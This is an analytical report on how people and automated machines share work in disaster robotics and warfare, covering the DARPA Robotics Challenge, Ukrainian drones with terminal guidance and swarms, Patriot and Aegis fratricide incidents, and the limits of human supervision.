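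The finals, held in Pomona, California, in June 2015, used real robots. According to *A Coordinated Control Architecture for Disaster Response Robots* (2016), by TRACLabs, one of the competing teams, 23 teams had an hour to complete eight tasks in a row, without a power cable or safety rope. The robots had to drive a car, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs.

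At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, the operators sat in a garage on the other side of the fairgrounds. Once a robot went indoors, DARPA cut its link to 9,600 bits per second, with occasional one-second bursts at a higher speed. Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that the robots could handle basic actions such as walking and grasping, while people made all the high-level decisions. Because the link was poor, TRACLabs gave its robot more autonomy, but still let the operator interrupt it and adjust what it was doing.

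IHMC came second in the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals, completing all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Crowe (2015) reports in *7 Things We Learned After the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* that the winner, the South Korean team KAIST, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds. IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017) describes a control crew of four. One operator gave the robot its commands, a co-pilot read from a checklist based on mistakes made in practice, and two planners decided the order of work.

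The robot fell twice on the first day. It fell on the rubble because the crew had not selected the right walking settings for a steep step down, and on the stairs for several reasons, including a software bug and the crew's hurry to finish on time. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' accounts of the contest and found that all of the top six had made major operator errors, which led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. They concluded that the operators were responsible for the robots' good performance and for many of their failures. Their own robot could detect that it was losing its balance and freeze, which gave the operator time to step in and saved it from several falls.

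Teams divided the work between people and robots in quite different ways. According to The Robot Report, NimbRo, which came fourth, relied on more direct control, with nine people operating the robot during different tasks. Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) compared the teams' methods with their results in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, and found that balancing the abilities of operator and robot was one of several features associated with better performance. Because these comparisons are between ways of combining people and robots, they do not show how a robot able to run the course alone would have done.

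### Whether better machines need less teamwork

Most of this evidence comes from machines far weaker than today's. In 2013, Bradshaw and colleagues expected even the brightest machines to remain limited "for the foreseeable future" in how broadly they could reason, sense and adapt. In 2014, Johnson and colleagues justified leaving hose recognition to the operator by saying that software would never be as reliable as a person. Computer vision has since improved so much that designers can no longer assume that.

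For the 2015 finals, IHMC added vision software that helped its robot's operator find objects. In research over the following year, the robot found balls on a laboratory floor and picked them up by itself. The engineers still let the operator pause the robot and correct a badly placed footstep, but they hoped it would eventually complete the whole course autonomously.

Dependencies that come from a machine's weakness can disappear as the machine improves. In the battalion's table, better software could find the vehicle behind the trees without the pilot. It could also watch the whole picture and warn the analyst about people approaching, once someone realized that the pilot used to do this. The substitution myth is still a mistake, because the designers have to find the missing side effects and add them, but they may no longer need the pilot to supply them.

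Other dependencies would remain even if the software never made a mistake. Suppose the commander decides at half past five that she needs the road for ambulances. The software cannot work this out from the video, because the information comes from her. Sharing space also creates dependencies. If infantry are moving through an orchard below the drone, they need to know where it will fly, and the software needs their route. Shared goals also force choices between tasks, such as keeping the drone with this vehicle or saving its battery for one that matters more to the commander. Bradshaw and colleagues similarly ask what could be more troublesome than a colleague who works perfectly alone but cannot coordinate with anyone.

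*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) covers both kinds of dependency. It collects 361 requirements from 14 sources, including standards from NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, and sorts them into 6 categories and 21 subcategories. One requirement is that decision-support software must alert the operator when it can't handle a problem, which should matter less often as software improves. Two others are that users must be able to enter and change their priorities, and that the system must indicate whether a person or the machine is expected to do a particular job at a particular time. Those would be just as useful with a much more capable machine.

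Mavridou and colleagues also argue that handing control back to a person matters more as robots become more autonomous, because the person is further removed from the work. In the failures they analyse, the robot typically detects the problem and makes itself safe, a person chooses the response, and the two carry it out together. A more reliable robot would fail less often, but when it did fail, the person would have less practice and know less about what had been happening.

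The collection has 35 requirements about showing people the robot's condition, but only five about giving the robot information on its human teammates and nine about having it monitor their performance. The five specialists the researchers interviewed also thought that robots needed more information about people's priorities, condition and behaviour. This gap will matter more if machines take over more of the work, because a capable drone can fit its plans around the infantry only if someone gives it information about what they are doing.

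None of this proves that capable machines need people as teammates. The researchers kept only requirements that support joint work, so their collection shows what engineers ask for once they have decided to build a team. The argument from shared goals, shared space and changing orders is stronger, but it shows only that the machine must get information from somewhere. Software at headquarters could pass on the commander's new order, and two drones could coordinate with each other to stay apart. People will still be part of this exchange as long as they set the goals or move through the same space, but not every drone needs a person watching it.

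Armed forces can also replace some of this communication with plans agreed beforehand, which helps when an enemy may jam the link. If the drone always leaves the orchard by six, the infantry can plan around it even when they can't contact it. However, nobody can then move the drone earlier if the commander needs the orchard at half past five.

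## What people still do when a drone guides itself to the target

Jamming is one of the main reasons Ukraine has automated the last stretch of many drone flights. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by live video from its nose camera, usually through goggles, so soldiers call these aircraft first-person-view (FPV) drones. When the radio link breaks, the pilot loses both the video and the controls.

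### A strike by remote control

CSIS counts three to six people for a strike with one small drone, including a commander, an engineer, a pilot and a sensor operator. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes another crew member, the navigator. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served on a Ukrainian drone team for six months in 2024 and 2025. To save money, the team's drones had no compass or satellite receiver, so the pilot relied on his knowledge of the terrain and on spoken directions from the navigator, who usually had the attack drone's video and pictures from other drones tracking the target. In the best conditions, the team hit a target about 15 minutes after the request.

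The crew also needs to know what other units are doing. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone, and its forces coordinate them through battlefield-management software called Delta. It began in 2016 as a digital map drawn by volunteers for soldiers in the Donbas. According to CSIS, Delta now combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians, streams live video, and helps units tell friend from foe and keep their drones out of each other's way. The battalion's duty officer could use it to check whether another unit's drone was already over the village.

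A jammer can break the radio link by drowning the pilot's signal in noise. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 paper that draws on dozens of interviews, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment out to 200 or 300 metres, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. Hills and tall buildings also block the signal. Jajcay's pilots often sat as much as 10 kilometres away and began to lose contact as the drone came down near the ground. Sometimes they flew the drone higher first, pointed it at the target and hoped momentum would carry it there.

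According to Jajcay's records, enemy jamming brought down 31% of his team's flights. About 3% failed because nobody had warned the crew that Ukraine was switching on its own jammers, and at least another 3% failed because of interference from other drones.

### How terminal guidance completes the flight

With terminal guidance, the pilot still flies the drone to the area and finds the target in the video. He marks it on the screen and confirms the attack. A small computer on the drone then tracks the marked object from one picture to the next and steers towards it. The computer needs no signal from the pilot, so jamming around the target no longer stops the drone. In many systems, the pilot can correct the aim or take back control while the link lasts.

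The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack of this kind near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. A surveillance drone had found signs of a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses, and jammers had stopped two attempts to hit the site with ordinary drones. For the third attempt, a pilot with the call sign Lipa flew a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. His navigator, Bober, compared the picture with a digital map and agreed they had the right building. Lipa flipped a switch, and the drone dived. It lost contact on the way down but kept going and exploded against an outside wall while another drone filmed it. It was unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone inside.

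The software flew only the dive. People had spotted the Russian team, assigned Lipa the third attempt and picked out the building. Lipa concluded from the video that the Russians would now have to move.

The software can fail during the dive because it follows an image and has only a limited ability to recognize what the image shows. It may lose the target behind smoke or trees. CSIS lists fog, rain, snow and darkness among the conditions that make cameras less effective. The software may also switch from the marked vehicle to a similar one beside it. In a field test that The New York Times watched, a module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics chased a car along farm roads for half an hour, whatever the driver did, and the test pilot took back control each time before impact. But the car was alone, in daylight and in constant view. Traffic or a row of parked cars would have made the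 test much harder.

A decoy causes a different kind of error, one that the pilot makes and the software carries out. If he marks a wooden tank, the drone flies to it. Recognition software can warn pilots about some decoys, according to CSIS, but engineers have to keep retraining it as the enemy changes its tricks.

The hardest failure to fix occurs when a target's status changes after the pilot has marked it. The crew of the battalion's vehicle might climb out with their hands up, or medics might reach it and start treating the wounded. The vehicle looks the same, so the software keeps guiding the drone toward it. Better tracking doesn't help, because the tracking is already working as designed.

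### Which jobs go and which remain

The table compares the two kinds of strike job by job, based on an arrangement like Lipa's, in which a pilot flies most of the way and marks the target himself.

| Job | Remotely piloted strike | Strike with terminal guidance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what to attack and set limits | Commander | Commander, who has to foresee what might happen during the dive | Unchanged, but more depends on it |
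| Prepare the drone and its charge | Engineer | Engineer | Unchanged |
| Fit, test and update the guidance computer | Nobody | Engineer and supplier | New |
| Watch the sensor feeds and look for jamming | Sensor operator | Sensor operator | Unchanged |
| Fly to the target area | Pilot | Pilot | Unchanged |
| Give directions and check the location | Navigator | Navigator | Unchanged |
| Confirm that this is the right target | Pilot and navigator, until shortly before impact | Pilot and navigator, before the dive | Moved earlier |
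| Choose which part of the target to hit | Pilot, in the last moments | Pilot, when he marks the target, with small corrections while the link lasts | Moved earlier |
| Mark the target and check that the software has the right object | Nobody | Pilot | New |
| Steer the final approach | Pilot | Software | Gone |
| Call off the attack | Pilot, while the link lasts | Pilot, while the link lasts, but the drone now flies on without it | Shortened or gone |
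| Assess the result | People watching another drone's video | People watching another drone's video | Unchanged |

Steering is the only job that disappears completely, and self-guidance also creates new work. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company that makes a guidance kit, told CSIS that each new type of drone needs manual adjustments and that integrating the kit can take from several weeks to a month. That work happens only once for each type, but it spares the pilot the final approach on every flight.

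In long-range strikes, people do even more of the work before launch. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that attacks oil refineries deep inside Russia, told CSIS that he usually receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages that sets out the mission minute by minute. Analysts he has never met prepare the target analysis, with satellite images and details of air defences. Such a drone's flight path usually has more than 1,000 points to avoid those defences. When CSIS described the Lyutyi in 2025, software flew parts of the route and a person flew most of the final approach by hand, the reverse of how Lipa's drone works.

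### Calling off the attack

A broken link used to end most attacks because the drone crashed or drifted off course. Crews use terminal guidance so that the attack continues after the link breaks. But if someone has just walked up to the target, the pilot can no longer call off the attack, and the broken link is no longer likely to make the drone miss.

At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that loses its link 300 metres from the target, inside a portable jammer's range, flies without control for about 11 seconds. If a hill cuts the link just after the pilot marks a target 2,000 metres away, the drone flies for 72 seconds with nobody able to call it back. NORDA's early modules could guide a drone over only 400 metres, but its fifth version reached 2,000 metres by the summer of 2025. The longer range helps against hills and larger jammers, but the pilot may have to identify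 a vehicle when it takes up much less of the screen.

The battalion commander can make up for some of this before the launch. She can forbid the pilot from marking the vehicle while anyone is on the road, or have the reconnaissance pilot check the wider scene just beforehand. If she knows a school bus is due, she can wait. These precautions work only for events someone has thought of, whereas a pilot who could see and steer until the end could also react to unexpected ones.

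Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, combined human piloting with automatic functions. According to Just Security, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens. If a drone lost its signal, its software could adjust the flight path, identify and prioritize targets through the camera, and set off the charge on impact. Ukraine says the drones used AI to find and strike their targets after losing signal, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

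"Find" could mean two things here. The operator may have already chosen an aircraft, which the software then found again, much as Lipa's drone kept track of its building. Or the operator may have approved a group of aircraft and left the software to pick one. Either way, a military airfield stays where it is, so planners could study it and decide which aircraft mattered long before a drone took off. The battalion can decide much less in advance about a lorry on a public road.

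Armed forces can also defeat jamming and keep the pilot in control by connecting the drone to its pilot with a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds in flight. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reports that 70% of the drones the National Guard uses are now of this type, up from about a fifth. As long as the cable holds, the pilot can see the target and turn the drone away until the moment of impact. However, the cable can snag, and Jajcay adds that the drone cannot safely circle a target or double back. When he wrote, a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one. Even so, the National Guard's choice suggests that armies can respond to jamming without automating the dive.

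### Hit rates and training

CSIS reported in 2025 that automatic navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures are estimates rather than trial results. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed on them, but the people CSIS interviewed included manufacturers. CSIS calls the improvement three- to fourfold, which fits its figures only if the starting rate is close to 20%.

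How much the software helps depends on how often pilots hit without it. CSIS's interviewees also said that highly skilled pilots hit 30–50% of the time unaided. Jajcay's records show that 43% of his team's flights reached the intended target and exploded there, or 20–30% if missions the team had to decline are included. If guidance had saved every drone the team lost to enemy jamming, and all of them had then hit, the team's rate would have been 74%. CSIS's upper range is therefore possible, but only on a generous assumption, since some of the rescued drones would have missed anyway, and on about a tenth of flights the drone hit but its charge failed to explode. Other weapons had also already struck most of the team's targets, so its results may be a poor guide to attacks on moving vehicles.

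Ukrainian technicians who work with AI-guided drones told The New York Times that the drones were brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. The software could still improve results greatly on average, because it outperforms pilots who have lost their video feed, even though a good pilot with a clear link can do better.

Jamming has become less of an obstacle since Jajcay's service. Axe's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) reports that Ukraine began using AI guidance on a large scale on FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range, fixed-wing drones in 2026, and that this largely solved the problem Jajcay had described. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) cites 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026 by drones with a range of 30 to 200 kilometres. That figure shows how widely Ukraine uses these drones, but the hit rate cannot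 be calculated without the number of launches. Radio Svoboda's *86% БпЛА долітають до цілі. Яка мета української кампанії middle strike?* (July 2026) reports that 86% of the drones in this campaign reach the target. Reaching a target at such distances also depends on the route and on Russian air defences, so the 86% cannot be attributed to terminal guidance alone.

Training times have also fallen, but by less than a quick comparison suggests. Jajcay says that the standard Ukrainian course for drone pilots lasts about five weeks and that its graduates still need practice at the front. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day. But a pilot in Lipa's position still has to fly the drone to the target by hand before he can use the software, so he still needs the rest of the course. Only a drone that could also take off and navigate by itself would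 make that training unnecessary.

### The controller who clears air strikes

A joint terminal attack controller is a soldier, usually with ground troops, who directs aircraft during an attack and gives the pilot final clearance to release a weapon. The bomb would fall without this clearance, whereas a manually flown drone will miss if nobody steers it. Armed forces require the clearance so that someone who knows where the friendly troops are agrees before the weapon is released.

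In the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), Eric Sanderson, a US Air Force officer who works in this field, and the data scientist Aaron Hinton discuss the future of the controllers who direct air strikes. These controllers currently manage routes, flight safety and airspace largely by hand, and dictate a formal attack briefing to the pilot. Sanderson and Hinton expect small drones to take over some of the dangerous work of marking targets. A controller could hide far from the target while a drone pointed a laser at it to guide the bomb.

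They also propose an "Artificial RTO", named after the radio telephone operator who monitors and logs a commander's radio traffic. The program would transcribe the controller's conversations, follow the digital map and look up the current rules. A language model would interpret what people said, but conventional software would do the arithmetic because language models can invent answers. In their example, a controller asks for a 500-pound bomb. The program finds a protected civilian building 250 metres from the target, calculates that the blast could affect it and suggests a 250-pound bomb, which the controller accepts.

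Later, a drone could find the target, work out the angle of attack and draft the whole briefing. The controller would review and validate the plan and give the final clearance, perhaps for several aircraft at once. This is a proposal with an invented example, so it gives no evidence of how well controllers would do the remaining work. Reviewing a plan may also be harder than it sounds, because a controller who has built an attack step by step knows which facts he was unsure about, while one reviewing a finished plan would need the program to show him. The program can warn him about a protected building on its list, but not about a family that took shelter in a barn that morning, unless someone has reported them.

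Sanderson and Hinton choose to have a human give the final clearance. Drones once needed pilots because software was too weak to replace them, but a program that can draft the briefing could also send the clearance. A human will therefore keep this role for as long as the people who write the rules want.

### Fewer people for each strike

Even if the crew stays the same size, each target hit can take far less work. Suppose four people spend 15 minutes on each attempt, or one hour of work in total. At a hit rate of 15%, a successful strike takes nearly seven hours of work on average. At 75%, it takes an hour and 20 minutes, a fall of four-fifths. Starting from Jajcay's 43%, the reduction is closer to two-fifths. CSIS similarly reports that crews with automatic navigation can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The calculation leaves out the work of building and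 delivering the drones, which also falls when a crew uses fewer of them.

Software that coordinates several drones reduces the crew needed for a mission. Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025) reports that software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer cuts the number of operators from nine to three, leaving a navigator, a planner and a drone operator. Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer's founder, says in the article that Ukrainian forces have used the software in more than 70,000 operations. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) describes a night attack with three drones. The operator set a search area and ordered the drones to attack once they had located the target. One drone found the Russian position and plotted a route, and the others decided when to drop their bombs.

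The crew figures are the company's own and count the people who run the mission, but someone also has to load the bombers, which can carry 25 small bombs each. Six fewer operators is still a large saving for an army short of soldiers, well beyond relieving one pilot of the final approach. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026) describes a British test in Wales in which eight drones took off by themselves and located a simulated armoured column. A human operator then gave the whole swarm permission to attack with a single approval, though one person can supervise only a limited number of machines.

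Swarmer aims "to replace all UAV operators", according to *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026), which adds that nobody will predict when this might happen. Replacing them would remove the pilots' jobs in the table, but the commander's decision, the loading and the assessment would each need a separate replacement.

Software on some drones may already be choosing individual targets. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says that the Hornet, which Ukraine uses against supply lines, can select its own target and recognize a Russian truck without a connection to its pilot. RSIS calls the Hornet semi-autonomous, but if crews use it as Barros describes, it is fully autonomous in selecting and attacking targets, as Russia's V2U reportedly is. One person could then send ten Hornets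 to a stretch of road without a pilot marking a vehicle for any of them. Before launching them, that person would have to find out whether civilian lorries also use the road.

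## How people supervise weapons that fire automatically

Air defence crews usually watch a screen while their weapons pick targets, and they can stop an attack. This is called supervisory control, or having a person on the loop. A crew that launches a Hornet, by contrast, may have no contact with it when it picks a truck to attack. Armed forces have used supervisory control to protect ships and bases for about forty years, and accident investigations show in fair detail what the supervisors were able to do.

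### The supervisory cycle

The machine's radar detects an object. Software tracks the object, classifies it as an aircraft or a missile, and either proposes an attack or starts one. An operator watches this on a display, judges whether the software is right, and may stop the attack. The software may change its classification as new radar data arrive, and the operator then has to judge again.

Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, can run this cycle in two modes. John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode it holds its fire until an operator authorizes a launch, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes. Only semi-automatic mode therefore has a human link. The difference matters most when the operator is confused or late, because doing nothing prevents an attack in semi-automatic mode and permits one in automatic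 mode.

The operator needs a display that shows facts such as the object's speed or a list of friendly flights, so that she can check the software's conclusion against them. She needs time to judge the attack, and practice with cases in which the software was wrong. She also needs the authority to overrule the machine and a control that can stop the attack before the missile arrives.

People also need time to absorb information. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a hypothetical program that advises air traffic controllers on landing order. If controllers cannot understand the advice in time, they cannot use it. After this happens often enough, they may start to ignore the program or follow its advice without understanding it.

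### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships use as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, it finds, tracks and fires at targets by itself, at a range of about a mile. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 1,500 metres in five seconds. An operator can order the gun to stop, but in five seconds she will learn almost nothing beyond what the radar has already measured. Her knowledge of nearby ships and aircraft is useful earlier, when the crew decides whether to switch on automatic mode.

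Putting a weapon in automatic mode can also lead it to hit friendly forces. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American frigate Jarrett had its Phalanx gun in an automatic mode when the battleship Missouri, a few miles away, released chaff to confuse an Iraqi missile's radar. The gun fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

Aegis, which connects the radars, computers and missiles of larger American warships, gives its crew more time and more information. The crew can let it fire automatically at objects that meet preset rules, or decide each time whether to fire. But more time does not help much if the display is confusing. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) examines the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew made the decision to fire themselves, about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar.

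Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. The display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Operators had to work this out from successive readings, in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued for an indicator of this rate in the 1970s and ended up screaming at his boss.

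Another possible explanation is that the computer gave the airliner a new track number and attached the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received the wrong aircraft's altitude. Ding does not settle which explanation is right. The crew also lacked practice using Aegis under stress, and a fellow officer said the man directing the ship's weapons used his screen for sticky notes.

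A Patriot crew typically has less time than the crew of the Vincennes had, and a narrower view. Two soldiers watch radar screens in a compartment on a truck and depend on battalion headquarters for much of what they know about the rest of the sky. Patriot units work under Air Force control, which limits the crew's authority, although in early 2003 a battery could fire in self-defence without asking permission.

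### The Tornado

When American and allied forces invaded Iraq in March 2003, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles, which follow a high arc towards their target. Crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

Just before three in the morning on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that, as the aircraft began its descent, a Patriot crew saw a symbol on their display that meant an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The Patriot system sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed the pilot and the navigator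 instantly.

The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had failed, probably because it lost power, and that the cockpit gave no warning. The missile battery could have tried a simpler IFF code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered the many types found around the world, not just those that Iraq had, and a descending Tornado met them.

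The crew had followed the rules for self-defence and their Army training, which taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They had the authority to hold fire and at least some time to decide, but little information from outside the machine and no training to recognize a false alarm.

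Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, which destroyed equipment but hurt nobody.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was destroyed, Patriot commanders wanted another check before any missile was fired. They left their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone made the launchers ready.

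On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back from a mission near Karbala, in central Iraq. Two Patriot batteries and their command centre all showed a ballistic missile on their displays. US Central Command found that these matching reports made everyone more confident, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), citing unnamed sources, adds that the display gave a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point at one of the batteries, called Echo.

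The officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so once a launcher was ready, the system fired and killed White. The officer either did not know that his order would have this effect or forgot under pressure. Keeping the launchers on standby meant that a person had to act before the system could fire, but the officer could take that action without realizing that he was deciding to fire.

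Accounts differ on what was on the screen. Hawley attributes the track to interference between radars and says that no missile existed. After launch, the Patriot missile searched for a target with its own radar and found White's aircraft. Central Command concluded that the crews had mistaken the F/A-18 for a missile and that the command centre had ordered the launch. This may be impossible to settle because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working. If several radars close together created the false track, as Ding describes, their matching readings were poor evidence of a missile because they all contained the same error.

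Alpha, a battery about 100 miles to the south, nearly shot down the other F/A-18 in White's flight. Riggs's sources say its officers were ordered to launch but had more time than Echo's, so they checked the flight data first and held their fire. The next day, Echo had lost contact with the command centre when its display showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. Its officers had permission to fire but no longer trusted the system, so they did nothing. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. If these accounts are right, soldiers with much the same equipment could supervise it well when they had either time to check or a reason to doubt it.

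### What investigators found

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The Board thought that largely automatic operation, with crews who trusted the software, would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

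Even a low error rate is a problem in such conditions. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so nearly one alarm in three would have been false. The real number of false alarms was probably much higher. Riggs, who travelled with a Patriot battalion, reports hundreds of false tracks. Before the invasion, he watched its soldiers prepare for an incoming missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had almost hit a Navy F-18.

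Some people in the Army already knew about the problem. A battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the war, according to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, but nobody told the units in Kuwait. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, but Hawley says in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that this information did not reach the training courses. An Army board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training and criticized the training for teaching rote drills instead of judgment.

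Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who led its study of the shootdowns, traces them to decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether anyone could do them. Then, after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army cut crew training and assigned less experienced people to the crews. It had accepted a version of the substitution myth, that better software can make up for less skilled operators. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", even with someone at the controls.

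Hawley had warned the Army about this in 1992, so he may have been inclined to see the shootdowns as proving him right, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticized training that taught crews to trust the machine. Ding puts more weight on how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors wrote detailed requirements first and let soldiers test the result only when it was too late to change much. Three accidents and one success are too few to establish how often this leads to disaster, but they show why retraining a crew may not be enough.

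### Why watching is hard

Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air defence school, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People struggle to concentrate for long on a screen where nothing unusual happens. A machine that is usually right makes this worse, because each correct result gives the operator less reason to check the next one. This is one source of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

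Operators' skills also fade. An operator who approves every launch gets regular practice in judging targets, but one who watches a machine do it gets little. Hawley compares this with airline pilots who rely so heavily on the autopilot that they lose some of their ability to fly by hand. Simulators help, but it is hard to train people for rare situations that nobody has thought of, and those are the situations in which an operator is most likely to have to intervene.

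When the machine fails, the operator has to take over suddenly, often without having followed events closely. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003 had about a minute to notice that something was wrong, work out what had been happening and decide what to do.

Hawley borrows the phrase "dangerous middle ground" for automation that works well enough for people to stop paying attention but still needs them. More reliable software does not necessarily solve this problem, because crews are less prepared for failures when they happen less often.

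### What the Army changed

The Army gave Patriot a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each attack, as described in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). This setting does what commanders had wanted from putting launchers on standby, without the risk that readying the launchers would cause the system to fire. The Army also added more checks before a launch, and instructors began using incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees how to question the software's classification.

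The Army made less progress with training time and experience. Hawley's team tried a course in which experts coached crews through difficult cases, and got good results. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army largely failed to adopt the teaching method. By 2017, courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became highly skilled at this one. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script.

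After White's death, the Air Force took the more drastic step of barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile could arrive before a unit received permission to fire. Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of combat, and that it was lucky Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation used the Patriot shootdowns to argue for a law that would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. It says that people need at least about three seconds to form even a basic understanding of a situation, and that extra time helps little after about seven. It also worries that modern AI will be harder to supervise than Patriot, which followed fixed rules that engineers could at least trace after an accident.

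A minimum time would help with some weapons, but the Tornado shootdown is a poor example. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the operator had less than ten seconds, while the British inquiry put the time at about a minute, twelve times the proposed minimum. The Patriot crew still fired, because they had the wrong information and the wrong training. The proposal also exempts defensive weapons that must fire without delay, which might well include Patriot when defending against ballistic missiles. It does acknowledge that time is not enough without training and a good display.

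### How many machines can one person supervise?

The Patriot crews had one system to watch. Armed forces that want to save operators would like one person to look after many machines, and researchers use a simple formula to estimate how many. "Neglect time" is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and "interaction time" is how long a person needs to deal with it before it can go back to working alone. The number of machines one person can manage, called the fan-out, is:

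**Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

Suppose a pilot controls several drones, each of which can fly for 50 seconds without help and then needs 10 seconds of her attention. While one drone flies alone, she has time to deal with five others. She can therefore manage 50 ÷ 10 + 1 = 6 drones.

Now suppose that each interaction takes 10 seconds longer, perhaps because the video is slow to load or she needs to remember what that drone was doing. Each drone now takes up 20 seconds of her time, and the fan-out falls to 50 ÷ 20 + 1 = 3.5, so in practice she can manage three. Faster video or a clearer display might help her as much as a more independent drone would.

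The formula assumes that the drones are alike, that they need help at regular intervals, and that the pilot never gets tired or makes a mistake. In an attack, drones often need help at the same time because they reach the target area together. If all six find a possible target at once, the last one waits 50 seconds for her, or 100 seconds with the delays. The result is closer to an upper limit than to a safe number. It also measures only whether she can keep the drones working, not whether she can judge their targets properly.

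In the last experiment of DARPA's OFFSET programme, in 2021, one person directed more than 100 drones and ground robots around a mock town. The operator chose a "play", such as surrounding a building, and software divided the work among the machines. If the operator had instead handled each machine separately, for 10 seconds at a time, every machine would have had to work alone for more than 16 minutes between interactions. Julie Adams, a roboticist at Oregon State University who worked on the trials, reported that operators' estimated workload often rose above the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that they still completed their missions.

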